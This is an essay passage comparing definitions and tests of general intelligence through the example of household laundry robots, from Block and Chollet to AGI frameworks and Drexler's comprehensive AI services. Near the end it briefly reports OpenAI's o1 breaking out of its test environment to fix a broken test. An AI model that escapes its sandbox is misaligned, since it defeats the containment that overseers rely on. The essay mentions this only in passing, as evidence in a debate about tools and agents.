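In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine whose builders have foreseen every case. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block supposes that a large team writes down every such conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible, and stores them in the machine. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types its next line. It therefore always has a sensible reply.

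Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. He concludes that intelligent behaviour isn't enough to make a system intelligent, because how the system produces that behaviour also matters.

He extends the idea to a robot. If its sensors register the world in finite steps, as a digital camera does, it can receive only a finite number of different inputs in a given time. Programmers could in principle store a sensible action for each. The robot would then deal with the red sock, the pen, the blanket and a flooded floor exactly as a person would, using only a list and a fixed rule for looking things up.

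So narrow tasks can add up to general capability in principle, but the list of tasks would be too long. Block considers the objection that his machine would need to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, which is fair, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence. But a household needs a robot that someone can build. If each of 15 garments in a basket could have any combination of 20 complications, a complete list for that basket alone would have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, entries, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

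A buildable robot has to cover those cases with much less storage. Simon's rules about pens and socks do this by treating complications separately. A general model does it by applying what it learned from some cases to others. In practice, general ability depends on handling far more situations than anyone has listed, and a lookup table, unlike these two designs, handles only the listed ones.

Matching a person's behaviour would be enough for the competence claim, because "human-like" there refers to what the robot does at home. Block's argument gives a good reason not to call a robot intelligent if it takes its actions from a lookup table, but an owner whose blanket is dry by seven would have no complaint.

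How the robot works is still evidence of how it will behave, since nobody can watch it in every situation. Block describes a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. His games look like a genius's, but they give no reason to expect him to play well against one opponent alone. Similarly, a thousand days of good laundry decisions are weak evidence that the robot will handle the next unfamiliar day well if it was repeating its programmers' decisions, and stronger evidence if it worked out each decision for itself.

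### No general part, no general whole?

The washing machine, the folder, the sorter and the cart may well all be narrow, but it doesn't follow that the system they form is narrow too. Sceptics sometimes make this inference, which is an example of the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must have, or lack, whatever each of its parts has or lacks.

Computers are a clear counterexample. A NAND gate is a small circuit that outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. It is about as narrow as a device can be, yet engineers can build any digital circuit from enough NAND gates, including the processors that run general models.

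Optimists can make the same mistake in reverse by assuming that if each machine does its task as well as a person, the whole system does housework as well as a person. The simulated robot with the wrench was good at each skill but still often failed the whole job.

Some properties carry over from parts to wholes. If all four machines are in the basement, the laundry system is in the basement. A sceptic can therefore repair the short argument by giving a reason why generality can't come from narrow parts. McCarthy (1996), in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, held that a robot with human-level intelligence needs a general world view in which to organise facts. That is a reason to doubt that a system whose parts share no information could be generally capable. But it leaves open whether the world view must be in one general part or could be spread across many narrow ones.

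Fodor's argument has a similar gap. He gives good reasons to think that no encapsulated system can do what central thought does. To rule out a chain of narrow tasks, he would also need to show that encapsulated parts can't form a whole that isn't encapsulated. A computer built from NAND gates is a modest counterexample, since each gate responds only to its own two inputs but the computer can use anything in its memory.

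The four laundry machines are much worse building blocks than NAND gates. Any gate's output can serve as any other gate's input, so engineers can connect millions of them in any pattern they need. Almost nothing in the house except the storing cart can use a stack of folded shirts as input. Gates are also useful only because somebody designed the pattern of connections, which accounts for most of a processor's complexity. If narrow household machines ever add up to a general robot, most of the work will probably have to go into what connects them, but the third premise allows only a fixed rule for connecting them.

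## Where would the line between a chain and a general agent fall?

Suppose an engineer adds skills to the laundry system one at a time, first ironing, then sewing on buttons, then watering the plants. No single addition seems to turn a narrow robot into a generally capable one. But if the engineer continued until the robot could do everything a capable person does at home, it would be strange to keep calling it narrow.

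Greek philosophers posed the same puzzle about a heap of sand. One grain is not a heap, and adding one grain to something that is not a heap never seems to make it one. Repeating that step a million times leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains are not a heap. Philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Some think a heap begins at an exact number of grains that nobody can discover, and others think a medium-sized pile is a heap only to some degree.

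The line between a chain of narrow tasks and a general agent is blurred, but there are clear cases on either side, such as a washing machine and an experienced housekeeper. Any exact cutoff, such as 500 chores, would be partly a matter of choice, like a country's voting age.

But a gradual boundary doesn't guarantee that the engineer will ever cross it by adding skills. A robot with a million skills may never become general if it can't perform them in sequence, just as a million grains of sand laid out singly never form a heap. Skills also differ from each other much more than grains of sand do. Ironing adds one chore, but the ability to learn a chore by watching someone do it once could add hundreds. The claim that one more skill never makes the difference is much less convincing for a skill like that.

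*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) treats general intelligence as a scale rather than something an agent either has or lacks. That is probably right, but the scale could plausibly measure at least five different things in a household robot.

### Five possible measures

The simplest way to draw the line is to count tasks, but the count depends on how finely someone divides the work, as the competing lists of laundry steps showed. Even if everyone agrees on the list, a robot that can do many tasks may not be generally capable. The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that unlimited built-in knowledge or training can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks while it has little or no ability to generalise. Block's imaginary machine, which stores an action for every situation, is the extreme case.

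Success on unseen combinations avoids that problem, because the builders can't have stored the answers. But a robot can handle thousands of new combinations and still be very narrow. For example, a wardrobe robot with 20 shirts, 15 pairs of trousers and 10 pairs of socks could lay out 3,000 different outfits. If it practised 100 of them and can lay out the other 2,900 perfectly, it has an excellent record on unseen combinations, even though it can only lay out clothes.

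Chollet prefers to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His definition takes four things into account:

- The scope is the range of tasks on which we compare systems.
- The priors are whatever knowledge the builders put in at the start, such as a model of how cloth bends.
- The experience is the practice or recordings the system needs.
- The generalisation difficulty is how far the new tasks differ from what the system has already met.

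If two robots end up folding equally well, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less practice is more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, raises doubts about whether intelligence is only efficient learning but treats efficient learning as a sign of it.

This measure makes the idea that tasks "add up" fairly precise. Suppose the first chore takes 1,000 demonstrations to teach. If every later chore also takes 1,000, as it might with separate machines, 100 chores take 100,000. If instead each chore makes the next one easier, so that the second takes 500, the third 333 and the *n*th 1,000/*n*, the hundredth takes only ten and all 100 together take about 5,200. These numbers are invented, but a company could measure the real ones. If the number of demonstrations needed for each new task falls steadily, the earlier tasks are contributing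 something to the later ones, whereas if it stays flat, the robot is only adding tasks to its list.

The measure works badly for a robot that has finished learning. A robot that did every ordinary chore well but could never learn another would score poorly, even though most families would be delighted with it. The measure would also give an excellent score to a new robot that could learn anything from one demonstration but hadn't yet seen any, even though it couldn't do the laundry yet. That is why the definition of general capability at the start includes tasks a robot can do *or* quickly learn.

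A fourth possibility is to count the problems a robot solves without human help. Factories are a difficult case for this test. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes "dark factories", which robots run without people or lights. At one in Japan, robots build a new robot every 80 seconds. They need hardly any help, but only because engineers removed nearly every surprise in advance, and a person still comes in for repairs the robots can't make.

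Capable people ask for help quite often. Someone whose washing machine floods the kitchen may well call a plumber. Builders can also decide how much help a robot asks for. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes one agent, with the same model and tools, at five levels that differ in what the user does. An owner might want even a very capable robot to ask before every hot wash. A fairer measure of capability would be the share of unplanned problems that the robot notices and either solves or takes to the right person.

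The last candidate is the ability to choose among competing goals. For example, a blanket has to be dry by seven, but the spin cycle would wake the baby next door. Being able to choose is not enough, because a lift does that with a fixed rule when people on three floors press the button at once. A harder test is whether the robot can resolve a conflict between goals that nobody ranked beforehand.

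A robot doesn't need goals of its own to count as a general agent, though. A hotel housekeeper who follows the manager's priorities all day is no less capable for it, and understands when two instructions conflict and which one the manager would drop. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the complexity of an agent's goals as a separate dimension from its generality.

### A formula that covers every environment

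Researchers face the same choice of measures when they define artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI with the breadth of human abilities. The most ambitious attempt is a single formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. Each term has a plain meaning:

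- **π**, the agent, is a rule that chooses the next action from everything it has observed and done so far.
- **μ**, an environment, is whatever the agent deals with. It sends back observations and rewards.
- **E** contains every environment that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
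- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment gets. It halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count most.

An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit description gets about one in a billion. Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. A person who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights favor agents that guess the simpler pattern.

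Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it is useless at everything except chess. A program that only keeps a table of which actions brought rewards would score higher, because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. A folding machine would score as low as Deep Blue.

The formula covers physical work, because it allows any sensors and any means of acting. But a description of a family home would be so long that the formula would give the home almost no weight. A robot could go from hopeless to excellent at housework and its score would hardly change, and a program good at thousands of tiny puzzles could outrank it. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score especially well either, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

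The weights also have problems. No program can calculate K exactly, and its value depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used for the descriptions. In a language with a one-letter command meaning "the Smiths' laundry", the Smiths' laundry would be one of the simplest environments. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change the ranking of agents, but they expect only minor effects on highly intelligent ones if the language is simple. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) stresses the worst case, in which choosing the right language can make any agent optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the measure.

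For a household, the formula is more useful as an idea than as a test. It explains why being excellent at one thing doesn't make a robot general, but it gives a scale with no cutoff, so it doesn't set a line between a chain and a general agent.

### Definitions that leave out the hands

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, proposes grading systems by how well they perform compared with people, from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (better than everyone). It separately classifies each system as narrow or general. Deep Blue is a level 4 narrow system because it outplays at least 99% of skilled adults at chess. ChatGPT was a level 1 general system.

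The framework defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard of performance. The choice of standard can greatly change a robot's range. If a robot succeeds at folding 99% of the time, ironing 80% and sewing on buttons 50%, its range is three tasks at a standard of 50%, two at 75% and one at 95%. The framework also has only two columns for breadth, so a robot that does one chore and a robot that does 30 could both be classed as "narrow".

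Morris and colleagues accept that physical abilities make a system more general, but they don't require any, and their "general" column is for a wide range of non-physical tasks. A robot that did all the housework perfectly and nothing else wouldn't qualify as general. VentureBeat's *Here is how far we are to achieving AGI according to DeepMind* adds that they judge a system by its potential, even if nobody has deployed it. That makes sense for a language model held back for legal reasons, but most of the evidence about a household robot would come from months in real homes. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also focuses on the mind, listing the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

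*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives AI models a percentage score. It requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten parts, including knowledge, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

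Neither model had hands, and the framework leaves out motor skills and touch, although the psychological theory behind it includes them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad human abilities from that theory, including touch, the sense of movement and the control of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left these three out because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of a machine's sensors and motors.

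There is good reason to leave physical skills out of a test of general intelligence. A person who is paralysed from the neck down can't fold a shirt but can plan a household's week, and nobody should call that person's intelligence narrow. But without physical skills in the test, a high score doesn't show that a robot can do housework.

Some of the ten parts still matter at home. One is long-term memory storage, which includes learning someone's preferences and applying them later without a reminder. A robot needs this to keep the hand-painted T-shirt out of the wash next month. GPT-5 scored zero out of ten for long-term memory storage, but its strong scores for mathematics and writing offset that in the total.

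*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this kind of compensation and argues that a general system should be good enough in every area. For example, a laundry robot that scores 100% for sorting, washing and folding but zero for storing has an average of 75%, yet it never finishes a basket. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would give both this robot and GPT-5 zero. That score understates what GPT-5 could do, but an ordinary average can hide a complete failure in one area.

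*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition also doesn't specify whether performance counts if someone has to prompt for it. The same question applies to robots. π0.7 managed the air fryer when a coach talked it through the steps, and the definition doesn't settle whether that counts as the robot's own ability.

OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", looks more promising for robots because it refers to work. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra likely marks the arrival of AGI. OpenAI based its case mainly on computer work, such as filling in forms, editing spreadsheets and building websites. Yet an improved version of Astra was among the models that failed to load the simulated washing machine. Both reports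 can be accurate, since a model can do many kinds of computer work well and still have trouble with a physical task such as loading laundry.

Legislators needed a definition for a different purpose, to decide which companies have which duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act doesn't say whether those tasks can be physical. As a rough test rather than a strict rule, guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025 suggest looking for a model that took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A network that outputs only movements wouldn't meet this test, however many chores it could do. The definition also applies to the model rather than the robot, so if a household's four laundry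 machines each run their own small program, the system contains no general-purpose model.

### Tests that need a body

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once predicted that no robot would ever be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* turned the remark into a test. The robot starts outside the front door of an ordinary home. It must knock or ring the bell, explain why it has come and wait to be invited in. Then it must find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee the way the householder likes it, and serve it in another room. It can ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. The householder has no connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of robots.

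In most robot tests, someone sets up the task first. In this one, the robot has to find the problems as well as solve them, for example by noticing that the only clean cup is in the dishwasher. The proposal also argues that engineers could program most of the coffee-making skills by hand, but building a coffeemaker into the robot would be much cheaper. The effort therefore makes sense only if the robot learns in a way that also works for similar chores.

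That argument was stronger when programming by hand was the main alternative to general learning. Companies can now record one chore in many homes and train a network on the recordings. A robot that made coffee in unfamiliar homes as reliably as Memo folds clothes might pass the test and still be unable to deal with a wet towel. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* treats the coffee test as a special case of an idea from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who proposed testing whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. Nilsson's test is harder to pass with one well-practised chore.

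The University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines* describes a robot that can make coffee in a busy kitchen, though this is a smaller task than going into a stranger's home and making coffee there.

In December 2025, *Can Claude teach me to make coffee* reported a version of the test that separated the coordinator from the hands. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from Anthropic, gave instructions and a person carried them out. Claude made three mistakes that it couldn't recover from without the person's help. Someone with experience would need about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, so Claude made one serious mistake for every 2.3 minutes the task would take that person. If such mistakes come at random, the chance of completing a seven-minute task without one is about 5%. This is a rough estimate from a single attempt, and models have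 improved a great deal since. The setup is still useful because the person's hands were capable, so the failures can be attributed to the coordinator.

Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, rank robots by the kind of physical work they can do commercially. Their five levels fit the laundry quite well:

| Level | What it requires | A laundry example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Scripted motion | Exact repetition in a fixed setting | Folding identical towels that always arrive in the same position |
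| 1. Intelligent pick and place | Recognising and grasping objects in varying positions | Moving clothes from a table into sorting bins |
| 2. Autonomous mobility | Finding a way through unfamiliar surroundings | Travelling from the bedroom to the washing machine |
| 3. Low-skill manipulation | Basic handling tasks where mistakes aren't critical | Loading the drum or folding a shirt |
| 4. Force-dependent tasks | Judging force and weight | Feeling for a pen in a pocket |

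In July 2025 they placed laundromat robots at level 3, in early pilots, and considered level 4 a research problem. Their example of level 4 is finding a phone in a pocket, which suggests that checking pockets, an early step in doing laundry, will be among the last steps robots manage.

The levels measure how difficult a robot's tasks are, not how many it can do. A robot that only folds clothes and one that does 50 similar chores would both be at level 3. The order isn't strict either, since a robot can be able to fold shirts at a table but not find its way to the next room.

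A household robot would therefore register very differently under each definition:

| Definition or test | Does physical work count? | Result for a robot that does all the housework and nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Yes | Almost no credit, because a home is so complex |
| Morris and colleagues | It helps but isn't required | Not general |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Credit only for reasoning, memory and perception |
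| OpenAI | Yes, if it is economically valuable | Not AGI, because most valuable work lies outside the home |
| EU AI Act | The Act doesn't say | Probably not general-purpose if its model outputs only movements |
| Coffee test | Yes | Pass |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | Nothing else does | Level 4, but a robot with one delicate chore could match it |

The seven don't measure how much of the housework a robot could take over or how it would cope with the rest, which is what a family would want to know. A definition from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), comes closer. It requires intelligence that is flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google DeepMind* notes that meeting this definition would require a robot body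 for some tasks. But the definition doesn't provide a scale.

### Can a system be general without being an agent?

So far "a general agent" has meant a single agent with a wide range of abilities. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that this range of abilities can exist without a single agent. He imagines a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited job. Together they could do any task, including building new services. He calls this comprehensive AI services. In a 2018 talk with the same title, he explained that "comprehensive" conveys the breadth that "general" conveys in AGI, without implying that there is one agent.

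A town already works somewhat like a chain of narrow tasks. Its residents can get a shirt washed, a pipe mended or a tooth filled, though no single person can do all three. The town as a whole has very broad abilities, but it would be odd to say that the town itself wants any of these things done.

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of the space like a tile, and a broader service is a larger tile. When a request arrives, the system looks for the nearest service. One way to do this is to represent every request and every service as a list of numbers. To compare two lists, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. With invented lists of only two numbers, scaled to the same length, it might go like this:

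- The request "fold a napkin" is (0.6, 0.8).
- The towel-folding service is (0.8, 0.6), which gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a close match.
- The drawer-opening service is (0.8, −0.6), which gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, no match.

Real lists can have thousands of numbers, and Drexler cites an algorithm that can search more than ten million of them in milliseconds.

A request may also fall between the tasks that existing services cover. If a household has services for flat sheets and shirts, and someone asks for help with a fitted sheet with elastic corners, a training service could adapt the closest existing skill. If that failed, a slower and more expensive research service could design a new one. Drexler thinks a system that can keep extending itself this way already counts as general artificial intelligence.

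He gives two reasons why such a system need not be one agent. The services can work against each other, as when one proposes a hot wash and another checks for reasons to reject it. And an owner can consult either separately, which wouldn't be possible if they were a single mind. But he accepts that people could build an agent out of services, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it.

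This is the most direct "yes" to whether narrow parts can add up to something general. But the collection works only because it contains two unusual parts, one that matches requests to services and one that creates new services. The four laundry machines have neither. Matching is also easier in software than in a home, where a request can be very close to a service in meaning while the shirt is in a position the service can't start from. Similarity scores between tasks don't detect that problem. Training also can't create a service that needs a stronger arm than the robot has.

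### Why agents might win anyway

Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in charity research at the time, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but lets a person decide whether to drive it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern calls such systems tools and gives two arguments against relying on them: people will prefer agents, and agents will also be more intelligent.

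One is economic. People want the job done, and instructions for doing it are only a means to that. Requiring a person to approve every step also slows the system down. If human decisions take up half the time a job needs, making everything else instantaneous would only double the speed. Speed matters less for laundry, since the washer-dryer takes three hours regardless. But if the robot has to wait for its owner to come home and press "fold", the laundry is still delayed by an afternoon, and the owner still has to think about it.

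Gwern also argues that acting helps a system think and learn. A system that can choose what to look at, how long to work on a problem and which data to collect will learn more than one that has to accept whatever it is given. For example, a robot can soon find out what is under a heap of clothes by pulling it apart, but a program that sees only one photograph of the heap may never find out.

There is also a short proof that the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent can always choose only to give advice, in which case it is a tool. Gwern acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when it shouldn't act. In a home, it might gain some of that experience through mistakes, such as shrinking jumpers. The proof also compares only the best possible systems, so it doesn't show which of two particular products is better.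 A cheap folding machine could easily be a better purchase than a general robot that folds badly.

Gwern's arguments weaken Drexler's position less than they seem to, because the tools Gwern discusses only give information, while Drexler's services can act. A folding robot moves shirts and decides where to pull, so it has most of the advantages Gwern describes. It is still a service as LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines the term, which requires a bounded result from bounded resources in bounded time, because it stops when the basket is empty. LessWrong contrasts a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals for an unlimited time.

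The remaining disagreement is whether open-ended goals bring a further advantage. At home they might. Most owners want the family to always have clean clothes without having to order each wash, so somebody has to notice the full hamper and remember the school trip on Friday. A set of services could come close to meeting this open-ended goal by running a small job every morning that checks the hamper and the calendar, orders a wash if necessary, and stops. After a year, the owner might have trouble telling this arrangement from an agent pursuing the open-ended goal, so the line between services and an agent seems blurred.

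More recent developments give each side some support. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective also tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This shows that the model persisted at an assigned task, but it is weaker evidence that the model has lasting goals of its own. The site also points out that companies build agents because customers want them, as Gwern predicted.

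GPT-6 Astra fits that prediction. Franzen reports that OpenAI designed it to carry out work across many programs instead of telling the user how to do it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that progress had been held up by people "writing connectors", the special links between an AI and each program it has to use. A model that can work a mouse and keyboard can use programs designed for people. In the home, a robot that comes with its own matching washer and dryer is like a model that relies on connectors, while a robot with hands good enough for any washing machine is like a model that can work a mouse and keyboard.

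On the other hand, general models get much of their knowledge from predicting text and images, before anyone trains them to act. HomeBody also looks rather like the systems Drexler describes, since it does the job someone asked for and stops. An owner could use such a system for a wide range of tasks without giving it any permanent goals, so the test for general capability shouldn't require agency in the strong sense.

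### Four designs compared

The five measures can be applied to four of the earlier designs: the laundry chain with a fixed list, Memo as a robot that folds laundry in homes, π0.7 as a network trained on many tasks, and HomeBody as a general model that calls skills.

| Measure | Fixed laundry chain | Memo | π0.7 | HomeBody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | One job in a few steps | One tested in detail, with many kinds of garment | Many | Two jobs shown, with five adjustable skills |
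| Unseen combinations | None | Not tested | Some, often with a coach | Two jobs, with the order worked out by the model |
| Cost of the next task | New programming and perhaps a new machine | New recordings and training | Sometimes only coaching | Only a request, if the five skills are enough |
| Problems settled without help | Those on the list | Dropped clothes and interruptions | Some poor starts and awkward positions | Can change the next step after a failure |
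| Competing goals | Fixed order | Not tested | Not tested | Plausible, but not tested |

The designs are hard to rank from narrow to general. Memo has by far the best evidence of working in ordinary homes, but only the fixed chain does fewer kinds of work. HomeBody looks the most general, but the evidence for that is two demonstrations. A single score would hide these differences, so a profile like the ones Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw up is more informative.

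What we count as the system also matters. Franzen reports that Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, using OpenAI's own software around the model. He adds that other models may have run in different set-ups. In August, NVIDIA had reported 100% on the public part of the test and credited the architecture it had built around a model. Similarly, neither HomeBody's language model, which can't lift a towel, nor its picking skill, which can't plan, would get far in the table alone. The household is buying both, so it makes sense to grade them together.

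If there has to be a line, it should probably depend on how much work it takes to add a new task and who has to do it. For the fixed chain, a programmer has to supply the order of the steps and any missing skill. Memo's company has to train Memo on the new task. π0.7 may need only a coach. HomeBody can supply the order itself, so someone who cares mainly about recombining skills could reasonably draw the line just before HomeBody.

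Someone who cares about competence would draw the line further on, because HomeBody still depends on people for any skill outside its five, a limit that a capable person doesn't have. A person who has never unscrewed a pump filter can still find the manual when one clogs, put a tray under the machine and try to clear it.
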